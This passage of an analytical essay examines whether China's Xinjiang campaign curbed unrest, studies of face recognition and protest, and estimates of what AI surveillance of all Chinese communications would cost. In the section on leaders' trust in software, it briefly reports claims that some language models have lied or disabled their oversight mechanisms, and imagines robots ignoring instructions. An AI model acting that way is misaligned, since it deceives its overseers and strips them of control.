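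The campaign is an obvious possible cause of the fall in violence, but there are others. Zhang Chunxian had already raised police recruitment sharply in 2014 and 2015. Some militants had left for Syria, and tighter borders made it harder for them to return. Governments also tend to start crackdowns after unusually violent years, when violence would often have fallen anyway. To isolate the campaign's effect, researchers would need to compare it with a similar part of Xinjiang that didn't have the new measures, but Chen imposed them on the whole region within months.

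### What Tibet can and cannot add

Tibet offers a rough comparison because Chen governed only part of the Tibetan plateau. Tibetans in neighbouring Sichuan, Qinghai and Gansu shared a religion and many grievances with the Tibetans he governed, yet nearly all of the roughly 150 self-immolations took place in those three provinces.

However, the protests began around a monastery in Sichuan and spread through nearby communities, so they might have remained rare in Chen's region even without his police stations. The stations did not stop two men from setting themselves on fire in the centre of Lhasa in May 2012. Across all Tibetan areas, the protests fell from more than 80 in 2012 to a handful a year by 2015 and 2016. They also became much rarer in the neighbouring provinces, which had their own crackdowns but not Chen's.

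Tibet suggests that dense policing can keep a region quiet without interning a tenth of the adults, but it does not show that this would have worked in Xinjiang. As Zenz and Leibold note, Tibetan protesters after 2008 mostly harmed themselves, while Uyghur militants attacked police stations and crowds. Dense policing may discourage people from gathering but do little to stop an attack by three men with knives, like the one in Pishan.

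### Organised opposition and territory

The best evidence that the campaign prevented opposition comes from Urumqi in November 2022, when most of the marchers after an apartment fire were Han, although the dead were Uyghurs. The same health rules gave both groups the same reason to protest, but Uyghurs had much more to fear from the police. One night in one city is a small sample, but few other events let outsiders compare the two groups so directly.

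Securing territory is harder to count as a success, because China would almost certainly have kept Xinjiang without the camps. No separatist movement had governed any part of the region since the 1940s, and none was close to doing so in 2016.

Beijing wanted to keep foreign governments out of Xinjiang's affairs, but the campaign's treatment of the population led the United States and other Western countries to impose sanctions. The State Council Information Office reports that the Xinjiang government has had to support sanctioned companies and find new jobs for the people affected.

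### Face recognition and protest across China

Too much changed at once in Xinjiang to isolate the effect of surveillance technology there. The rest of China provides a better test. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared police purchases of face-recognition technology with local unrest across the country. They searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which public security bodies bought from face-recognition companies. One contract, with a city police force in the northeast, was for a system covering at least 30 million people. They measured unrest using a database of events extracted from news reports, which gave them 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

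The police bought more face recognition technology after unrest, so the best-equipped places are often those with the most trouble. Simply comparing unrest in places with more and less of the technology is therefore misleading. To get around this, the researchers used local weather, such as thunder, which helped predict whether a prefecture would have unrest on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. They then tested whether weather that favoured unrest led to less of it where the police already had more face recognition.

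The effect of favourable weather fell by a quarter when the police's stock of face-recognition contracts rose by one standard deviation, a statistical unit for the typical spread between observations. The same increase in the combined stock of face recognition and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference. Face recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies did not significantly reduce the effect either, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments.

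The study measures how strongly unrest responded to the weather, so it does not show that face recognition cut unrest by a quarter. In average weather, prefectures with more cameras and face recognition combined had more unrest, perhaps because police buy equipment where they expect trouble. The main result is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level in only two of the four reported versions.

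Unlike the weather, the purchases were a choice, so other measures that police took at the same time could explain part of the effect. The result barely changed when the researchers accounted for one such measure, police hiring. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which makes it less likely that censorship of the most sensitive events explains the findings. News reports may still miss more unrest where the police are better equipped to suppress it.

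The study has a large gap for Xinjiang because it excludes contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 per cent of the region's public security purchases of face recognition. Beraja and colleagues also avoid crediting China's political stability mainly to AI.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, helps explain why cameras alone made so little difference. It argues that earlier studies conflict because they treat all digital surveillance as one thing. People who see a camera may restrain themselves or move out of its view, while software that identifies people helps the authorities intervene. The paper finds that the second effect is stronger.

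Cameras seem to reduce ordinary crime. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, found that crime fell faster from 2014 to 2019 in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, especially crime in public view. To test whether cameras caused the drop, they used the fact that cities near camera manufacturers tended to install more cameras. Cameras are likely to deter thieves more than protesters, because protesters usually want to be seen.

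### Obedience and conviction

People who obey out of fear may behave exactly like people who have been persuaded. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) uses a mathematical model in which people weigh their wish to speak against the punishment they expect. When surveillance is imperfect, how much dissent they show depends partly on how much they want to express, but when it is perfect, it depends only on whether they are bold enough to accept the punishment. Those who are not stay within the permitted limits, whatever they think.

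If the model is right, a government learns less about people's beliefs as it watches them more closely, because loyal and disloyal people increasingly act alike. The model is a simplification, but Xinjiang's officials faced this problem when they counted who attended flag-raising ceremonies and still did not know which of those people were sincere.

Former detainees describe saying things they did not believe. Gulbahar Haitiwaji, a Uyghur woman who had lived in France and spent more than two years in detention, writes in her memoir that she confessed to the police without believing a word of it. Omir Bekali told the Associated Press in 2018 that detainees had to criticise themselves and their own people, and thank the Party before meals. He left detention hostile to the government and spoke against it publicly. These witnesses are not a representative sample, because people whom the camps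 persuaded would be less likely to leave China and talk to reporters.

People still in Xinjiang cannot speak freely about whether the campaign achieved its aims. In September 2017, about six months into the mass detentions, Zenz and Leibold judged that hatred and resentment persisted despite the apparent calm. Their interviewees made a narrower claim, that both Uyghurs and Han disliked or even hated Chen. Some Turkic Muslims may since have come to accept the government's view, or may welcome the new roads and jobs, but no survey could reliably distinguish them from people who were pretending.

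The government's conduct suggests that it doesn't believe it has won most people over. It still restricts Uyghurs' foreign travel and spends nearly as much on security as it did in 2017.

### Language, religion and births

A government that controls what children learn can change a people's identity without persuading the adults. In 2017, education authorities in Hotan prefecture ordered schools to stop using Uyghur. In 2023, UN human rights experts warned that state boarding schools were separating Uyghur children from their families and teaching them almost entirely in Mandarin.

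The State Council Information Office says Xinjiang protects minority languages, but also praises the results of teaching in standard Chinese. It describes schools where pupils from different ethnic groups share classes and dormitories, and reports that 86,000 pupils went on patriotic study trips to other provinces in 2024. Better Chinese will help many of them find work. They can learn it without losing Uyghur, but a child who boards at a Chinese-speaking school has few chances to learn to read and write Uyghur.

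Public religious life has shrunk a great deal. A 2017 regional regulation listed face veils and "abnormal" beards as signs of extremism. In 2020, ASPI examined satellite images of 533 mosques and found that about a third had been destroyed and another third damaged. Applying those rates to the whole region, it estimated that some 16,000 mosques had been damaged or destroyed since 2017. Beijing rejects the estimate and says it repaired or merged unsafe buildings. This evidence doesn't show how many people still pray in private.

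The fall in births is the easiest change to measure. Official figures show that Xinjiang's birth rate fell by 49 per cent, from 15.88 per thousand people in 2017 to 8.14 in 2019, while the national rate fell by about 16 per cent. OHCHR noted that in 2018 Xinjiang had 243 sterilisations per 100,000 people, compared with 32 in China as a whole. It found credible indications that officials had violated reproductive rights by enforcing birth limits coercively.

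Beijing attributes the fall in the birth rate to equal enforcement of the law, later marriage and the decline of extremism. The limit for minorities stayed at two children in towns and three in the countryside in 2017, so stricter enforcement can explain the fall but a stricter rule cannot. The detention of so many husbands must also have reduced births. Chinese officials point out that the Uyghur population grew by 16 per cent between the censuses of 2010 and 2020, but most of that growth came before the birth rate collapsed.

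### Cameras, police or fear of the camps

Police stations, data systems and camps all expanded within about a year, so no statistical test can separate their effects, though there are some clues. Urumqi had a dense camera network before Chen arrived, and across China cameras had no measurable effect on unrest unless police could identify the people recorded. The street-corner stations did not prevent the killings in Pishan, but they probably discouraged gatherings.

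Unlike street policing, the camps and prisons removed people who might have organised opposition and frightened those who remained. In Konasheher the authorities had detained about one adult in eight. If men made up the same share of detainees there as they did in the Industrial Park camp, nearly one adult man in five had been detained. Hardly any opposition movement could recruit with so many people detained and the rest afraid.

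Fear of detention also made the surveillance equipment more effective. After an alarm at a shopping mall, Vera Zhou stayed home because she feared being detained again. The same alarm would have been only a nuisance if the worst outcome were a fine. Detention therefore probably did the most to produce obedience, while police and software made the threat credible to people who had never been detained. The evidence for this is circumstantial, and Tibet became quiet without mass internment, which is a reason for caution.

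### Would it last with fewer guards?

After 2019 the authorities removed many checkpoints and closed some camps, and no known wave of violence followed. Street policing at the 2017 level was evidently not needed to keep the region quiet a few years later. But hundreds of thousands of people remained in prison, and everyone else knew the guards could return quickly. This partial relaxation therefore does not show what would happen if the government also released the prisoners and cut the security budget.

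Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that monitoring makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely, partly because they watch themselves and one another. The effect weakens as people get used to being monitored and learn that rule-breakers rarely face consequences. A government that relied on cameras alone would have to punish someone occasionally to keep people afraid of them. Fear may last much longer in Xinjiang, because so many people there lost relatives to the camps.

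Hidden opposition can also surface suddenly. The economist Timur Kuran argued after the revolutions of 1989 that people who hide their views from the government also hide them from one another, so each may think few others agree. When some of them protest and survive, many more may join, and a government that seemed secure can fall within weeks. If Kuran is right, a period of calm is a poor predictor of whether calm will last, though his theory cannot be used to predict when or whether people will revolt.

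Both regions that Chen governed have had earlier quiet periods that ended in riots. Lhasa was under martial law in 1989 and 1990, and had its next major riots in 2008. In 2004 Xinjiang's governor, Ismail Tiliwaldi, said the region had seen no bombings or assassinations in the previous few years. Riots broke out in Urumqi five years later. The present controls are far tighter than those of 2004, and the quiet has already lasted longer, but the government has kept most of its security spending throughout.

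## Whether AI could make such control affordable across China

If China extended the Xinjiang campaign nationwide, it would run short of staff before money, so AI would help most with tasks where it can replace people. AI can already monitor what people write and say for a few dollars per inhabitant per year. It can also do part of the work of judging who is a threat, although nobody can check how accurately it predicts who might cause trouble. Arrests, searches and guard duty still require police officers.

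| Task | What AI can do in late 2026 | What it might do soon | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading messages and calls | Read a whole population's words cheaply | Understand more minority languages | Planting microphones where there are no phones |
| Watching video | Find a face, a number plate or a described person | Interpret every camera continuously | Cleaning and repairing cameras |
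| Choosing suspects | Summarise a file and recommend a decision | Investigate a person's records unprompted | Finding out whether the suspicion is right |
| Restricting movement | Block tickets, payments and permits | Tailor restrictions to each person | Stopping those who walk past the barrier |
| Arresting and guarding | Patrol and report, using robots and drones | Restrain some people | Nearly everything else |

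### The price of reading everything

Suppose that everything a person says, writes and reads in messages comes to 40,000 tokens a day. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and 40,000 of them are roughly 30,000 English words, or more than three hours of steady talk. For the whole of China:

40,000 tokens × 1.4 billion people = 56 trillion tokens a day.

Each person would produce 14.6 million tokens a year. At $0.10 to $1 per million tokens, having a model read all of them would cost about $1.50 to $15 per person.

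Chinese prices are near the bottom of that range. Many police bureaus adopted a model from DeepSeek in 2025. A more recent DeepSeek model costs $0.15 per million tokens of new input at off-peak times and $0.30 at peak times, according to the blogger deepakness in *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines peak times as office hours in China. Doubleword, which runs other developers' models, charges $0.05 for the previous version of the recent model if the customer can wait up to 24 hours. The table assumes that the model writes one token of notes for every hundred it reads.

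| Model and terms | Cost per person per year | Cost for 1.4 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, run by Doubleword within 24 hours | $0.74 | $1.0 billion |
| V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $2.28 | $3.2 billion |
| V4.1 Flash, peak | $4.56 | $6.4 billion |

At 7 yuan to the dollar, the off-peak total is about 22 billion yuan, or 1.5 per cent of what China spent on public security in 2022. If the model reasoned at greater length, writing one token for every ten it read, the cost would rise to about 3 dollars per person. Transcribing speech would add to the cost, but transcription software is much smaller than a language model, and many phones can run it.

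Human readers could not have done this work. At 250 words a minute, a person would need two hours to read the record of one inhabitant's day, so reading everyone's every day would take more than 500 million full-time staff.

China also has enough computers to read everyone's words. Its models processed over 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026 (Jiang, *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference*, 2026). The reported daily total for June was more than 500 trillion (TechNode, *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows*, 2026), and a Tencent executive cited the same total for July (EconoTimes, *Tencent Executive Links China’s 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth*, 2026). Use may have more than tripled in three months, or the two totals may count different things. The 56 trillion tokens would be 40 per cent of the lower total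 and 11 per cent of the higher one.

This comparison makes the task look somewhat easier than it is. Much of the national total comes from AI agents that read the same material repeatedly, and DeepSeek charges only a fiftieth of the normal price for input it has recently processed. Nearly everything people say each day would be new, so little of it would qualify for that discount.

The amount of computing is a better measure. V4 Flash uses 13 billion of its parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, for each token. By a common rule of thumb, each of those parameters takes two calculations per token. Reading 56 trillion tokens a day would take an average of 17 exaflops, or 17 billion billion calculations a second. If the chips ran at a third of their rated speed, the system would need a rated capacity of about 50 exaflops. China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing at the end of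 June 2026, 177 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). Reading the whole population's words would take about 2 per cent of that capacity.

American limits on chip sales could not prevent this kind of surveillance, because China already has the chips it needs. The price of using AI is also likely to fall. The chairman of DataCanvas, a Chinese AI company, told Xinhua that tokens could cost a thousandth of today's price within three years. He has an interest in saying so, but having AI do the reading would be cheap even at today's prices.

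The state would still have to collect what people say and write. It has made the most progress with messages. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a private joke that never arrived. The joke was about a conversation that microphones picked up in September 2025, in which Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talked about organ transplants and living to 150. Spoken conversations in a kitchen or a field are much harder to collect. The police would have to turn phones into microphones that are always on, and people could respond by leaving their phones in another room.

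### Cameras cost more than words

A language model can also examine pictures, but there are far more of them. DeepSeek bills images as input tokens and charged $0.22 per million tokens off-peak for its experimental vision model. If each image came to 300 tokens and China had 700 million cameras, the highest common estimate, the cost would depend almost entirely on how often the model examined an image from each camera.

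| Images from each camera | Tokens a day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a day, chosen by simpler software | 21 trillion | $1.7 billion |
| One a minute | 302 trillion | $24 billion |
| One a second | 18,000 trillion | $1.5 trillion |

Looking once a second would cost about 7 per cent of China's GDP and, at the same efficiency as before, need more than seven times the country's AI computing capacity. Police have no reason to do this, because ordinary software can already pick out faces, number plates and crowds, so a language model needs to examine only the few images that matter. According to Weber, models such as DeepSeek's let police search hundreds of thousands of cameras for someone in a green hoodie, for example. Chip supply would limit continuous interpretation of all video for some years, but not this kind of search.

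The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined much fuller coverage in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom was asking how civilisation could survive if individuals became able to destroy cities. He warned that such a system could also protect despots from rebellion.

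He calculated that a system costing about 140 dollars per person per year could cover the world for less than 1 per cent of global GDP. That figure is a price at which the system would be affordable, not an estimate of its actual cost, and it would have to cover everything, including the tags, data storage and officers. In China it would come to 196 billion dollars a year, or nearly 1.4 trillion yuan, about as much as the country spent on public security in 2022. Reading everyone's words at off-peak prices would cost less than 2 per cent of that.

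Even 140 dollars per inhabitant would not pay for enough officers to watch everyone. If China spent all of it on officers at the average 2017 wage of Xinjiang's assistant police, it could hire 24 million. With 40-hour weeks, one officer would be on duty for every 240 inhabitants. Bostrom's system is therefore affordable only if its software can correctly filter out nearly everything it records.

### Can a model tell who is disloyal?

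The IJOP, Xinjiang's police data platform, used crude rules, such as flagging people for a high electricity bill. A language model could drop such a case if records showed that the household had bought a heater. It could also compare a person's explanation with their messages, or detect that several reports came from one hostile neighbour. Current models can do all of this with written records, and doing so would remove many of the most obvious false alarms.

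In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued that sufficiently powerful AI could break into almost any computer, read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with a government. The list might include people who had never openly said or done anything to reveal their disagreement. He thinks China has "hands down the clearest path" to AI-enabled totalitarianism because it combines advanced AI, autocracy and an existing surveillance state. The AI he describes, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", would be much more capable than the models Chinese police have announced.

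Amodei's critics question both his motives and his forecast. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports accusations that Anthropic stokes fear to limit competition, and notes its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Amodei also wants the United States to stop selling China chips, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. These interests are a reason to check his claims, but the low price of reading text with AI can be established without relying on them.

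In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview with Rory Truex, the political scientists Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan responded to the essay. Roberts accepts that AI could make surveillance more efficient, partly because a ruler would rely less on officials with interests of their own. But she expects people to learn what the software looks for and stop doing it. Pan adds that AI also produces vast amounts of new text, which could make it harder to sort through everything. She thinks no new technology favours rulers or citizens from the start, and recalls that many people once expected social media to bring down dictators. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, from the Norwegian peace research institute PRIO, takes a similar middle position and accepts that surveillance has made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously.

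Some researchers think repression makes the software worse. When people fear punishment, they stop writing what they think, so a model has fewer examples of dissent to learn from. Roberts attributes this argument, the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", to Eddie Yang of Purdue University. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reprints the abstract of a study of the dilemma. In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, the software became less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. Roberts says the weakness would matter most in a crisis, when people suddenly say things that rarely appeared in the software's training data.

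Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, says that adding foreign posts to the training data helps only partly, because Chinese users have their own puns and coded phrases. Law finds this hopeful, writing that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read". That claim is too strong for current models, which learn from enormous amounts of text in many languages and can often infer the meaning of a new euphemism from its context. But people who write nothing are still hard to assess, because their silence looks the same whether they are loyal or afraid.

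Chinese developers also have to censor their models. DeepSeek deleted Pan's whole conversation about planning a trip to the Great Wall when Mao Zedong came up. Roberts found that DeepSeek refused some questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. The police can avoid part of this problem by running a downloaded copy without the public app's filters, but a model trained to avoid politics may still be poor at analysing it.

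### False alarms in a population of 1.4 billion

Suppose the software reviews each person's activity every day and flags one in every 10,000 harmless days. It would raise 140,000 false alarms a day across China, even though an ordinary person would come under suspicion only about once in 27 years. The next table assumes that an officer needs one working day to clear each false alarm.

| Harmless days wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Full-time officers needed |
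|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 million | 2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 140,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 |

At the highest of these error rates, clearing false alarms would occupy more than three-quarters of the police force that Zenz and Leibold estimated for all of China in 2017. Even at the wage of Xinjiang's assistants, these officers would cost 115 billion yuan a year, five times the cost of the reading. At the lowest error rate, clearing false alarms would hardly affect the budget, so whether such control is affordable depends mostly on the accuracy of the reading.

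A second model could review the first one's alarms before anyone visited. That would help if the two made different mistakes, but models from the same company, trained on much the same text, tend to make similar ones. People still review the software's selections in censorship, where the stakes are lower than in an arrest. Law describes software that makes the first selection and people who decide the doubtful cases. Law also finds it unclear whether AI has reduced China's total security spending.

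Measuring the error rate is harder still. A developer can test face recognition on photographs of known people, but nobody has a list of citizens who would have joined a protest next year, and arresting someone makes it impossible to learn what they would have done. A government could run such a system for years without learning whether half its predictions were right or one in a thousand. If it treated private disagreement as the offence, it would have more evidence to test the predictions against, but the system would also flag far more people.

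### The cyclists of Kaifeng

In the autumn of 2024, students in Zhengzhou began riding hire bikes through the night to Kaifeng, 65 kilometres away, to eat dumplings. Many carried the national flag. According to Weber, the authorities could follow these rides for weeks with cameras and drones. The craze spread until tens of thousands of students blocked the highway, and in early November officials abruptly banned the rides.

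Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, regards the cyclists as proof that surveillance cannot remove human unpredictability, but they are better evidence of official hesitation. Officials could see the bikes, but had to decide whether a cheerful and patriotic crowd was a threat. Software that tracked the craze online might have shown them how fast it was growing, but could not have settled whether banning a bike ride would cause more trouble than allowing it. The mistake did the Party little harm, since the rides stopped.

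Most of his argument concerns the leaders. He points to the zero-COVID policy, which angered people who would otherwise have stayed at home. A government that controls the streets perfectly can still provoke its population with a bad decision, because better cameras do not help its leaders make better decisions.

Amodei thinks AI could help there too, as a "virtual Bismarck" that advises rulers on strategy. With good advice, China might have ended zero-COVID earlier and with more fever medicine in stock. But in 2022 officials avoided contradicting a policy Xi had defended. Chinese companies must train their models to respect the same political limits, so an AI's advice could easily leave out bad news too.

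### Tickets, cars and robots

Authorities can enforce some restrictions without physical force. In 2022 officials in Zhengzhou kept bank depositors away from the city by turning their health codes red. Weber imagines a broader version run by AI agents. After a protest, an officer tells a central agent to prevent another. Other agents identify the participants, bar them from public transport for two days, confine their cars to certain areas and warn their friends against them. Each protester must also spend an hour a day talking to a chatbot that mixes interrogation with political lessons. Officials step in only when something unusual happens.

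Most of these steps are technically possible today, because they involve changing records in systems that the state or large companies already run. No city is known to have combined them in this way. Blocking a ticket would stop only people who need one, and protesters would answer the chatbot only if some threat backed it. Weber suggests that a self-driving car could lock its doors and take a dissident to the police, but this would work only on dissidents who ride in one.

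Beyond that point the state needs a physical presence. Weber's essay opens with a prediction that robots will start arresting dissidents, but he later explains that Chinese police robots are only allowed to identify suspicious behaviour. They can guide people but cannot calm someone who is angry. The police motto is "digital assistants, not digital deciders". Hangzhou's humanoid police robot, Bin Xiaoxin, introduced in March 2025, is part of a network of drones, driverless cars and walking machines that can recognise faces and record crime scenes in 3D.

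Arrest is hard to automate because a machine would have to restrain someone who resists, in a stairwell or a crowded flat, without killing them. Killing is easier to automate, and Amodei fears swarms of armed drones that could follow every citizen. The threat alone might keep people off the streets. But a government that relied on such drones would have fewer ways to respond to minor disobedience than a police officer has. It would also risk turning a small protest into a massacre, as the Party did with soldiers in 1989.

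Guarding prisoners may be easier to automate than arresting them, since a prison is a closed building with known inmates. Xinjiang's camps needed many guards despite their locks and cameras. Robots could staff watchtowers and patrol corridors long before they could move a frightened person to hospital.

### Pei's informants

Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance relies mainly on labour and organisation. He gave his figures in an interview with China Leadership Monitor about his book *The Sentinel State* (2024).

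| Group | Pei's estimate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary informants | 9.8 to 15.4 million, or 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the population |
| People on the two main watch lists | 7.3 to 12.7 million |
| Uniformed police | About 2 million |
| Secret police, if China had East Germany's ratio | 8.5 million |

The informants, most of them unpaid, allow China to keep its secret police fairly small. Universities, neighbourhood committees and state companies share the work of surveillance. Local officials and informants check in person where people on the lists are. Before sensitive dates, such as the annual meeting of parliament, the authorities may assign five people to watch one important target. Such teams can keep watching a target who evades electronic surveillance by putting on a mask or leaving a phone at home.

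Pei carefully extrapolated the estimates from published county yearbooks, which inadvertently include some sensitive details. He acknowledges that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part of the system operates. Informants are therefore better documented than software, which may make them look more important than they are.

AI could still do some of the informants' work. A model that reads a neighbourhood's messages would detect much of what a talkative neighbour could report. But replacing unpaid informants would save the government little, while cameras and data networks need constant maintenance. Pei notes that face-recognition cameras stop working well unless someone cleans them, and that local governments pay about 85 per cent of domestic security costs. A visit from an informant who knows the family and the employer also frightens people in a way that an automated message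 may not.

Weber accepts that a knock on the door is the most effective way to intimidate people, but expects machines to make more and more of these visits. He and Pei disagree mainly about how soon this will happen. Pei described the system as it was in 2024, and most of the physical work is still done as he described. The work of reading the information collected has changed much more since then.

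### Fewer people to say no

Amodei's most important argument is that autocrats have always relied on other people to carry out repression, and many of those people refuse to go beyond a certain level of cruelty. He argues that machines would remove that limit, and he fears that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

Few officials in Xinjiang dared to refuse openly, but some quietly invented excuses for villagers or staged photographs of their work. An AI agent would review every file without lapses from fatigue. Replacing these officials with software would remove much of the campaign's unintended leniency, even without robots.

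Five people were responsible for Zhengzhou's red codes, which shows that such a system could need only a small staff. Their plan failed because the depositors could complain in public. A model that filtered every message might have prevented those complaints.

Rulers have reason to hesitate over a system that needs only a few operators, because a small group could seize it. According to Weber, Pei believes that the Party maintains rival security agencies partly so that no single one controls what the leaders know. Pei told China Leadership Monitor that only insiders pose a plausible threat to Xi's rule. A central AI that chose suspects and directed police would give enormous power to whoever maintained it, and Xi could not inspect its reasoning the way he can question a minister.

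The software may also misbehave without anyone ordering it to. Weber notes that some language models have already lied or disabled their oversight mechanisms, and he wonders whether a patrol robot that learns from experience might ignore instructions it found inefficient. Leaders must choose between officials who make mistakes and filter what they report, and systems that nobody fully understands. Keeping people in the chain of command can reduce the risk, but those people cost money and can still refuse orders.

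### Would the Party want this for the Han majority?

Watching selected people is much cheaper than treating everyone as a suspect. Pei's two lists cover slightly under 1 per cent of the population. The other 99 per cent can work, travel and trade with little police attention, and their taxes fund the surveillance. A Xinjiang-style campaign across China would subject them to checkpoints and monitoring by officials as well. It would cost about 4 per cent of GDP, not counting closed shops and lost investment. It would also have to make suspects of the families of the soldiers, police and officials the Party depends on.

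The Party also has less reason to fear most Han Chinese, because it does not regard their language or customs as signs of separatism. How willingly they accept surveillance is uncertain, since the government censors criticism of it. Lawfare warns against taking Chinese acceptance of AI at face value and names Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University who challenged AI surveillance in 2019, as one of its few prominent critics.

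But watch lists miss people like the blank-paper protesters. To look for them without putting police on every corner, the government could use software to read nearly everyone's messages cheaply and send officers only to the few people it flagged. If the software wrongly flagged each person once every 10,000 days on average, the reading and the officers would together cost about 34 billion yuan a year, less than 1 per cent of the cost of repeating the 2017 campaign nationwide at today's prices. Most people would notice nothing, so the damage to the economy would be small.

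This would already be near-total control in the sense that the Party would observe almost everything and act early, though without camps or home stays. The Party has the motive, the models and much of the data. The main doubts are whether the system would be accurate and whether leaders would trust a system they cannot check. If the software worked well, they might also need less violence. Bostrom similarly argues that a ruler would have less reason to order mass killing if an AI police force could keep the ruler in power without it.

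Cheap AI surveillance would be least useful in a severe crisis. Pei thinks the current system could be overwhelmed if economic stagnation drove another 1 per cent of the population into protest or other opposition. That is 14 million people, and assigning a team of five to watch each of them would take 70 million people. AI could identify most of the 14 million within hours and cancel their train tickets. But if they stayed in the streets of their own cities, the Party would have to resort to harsher methods, which would require police and soldiers willing to use them.
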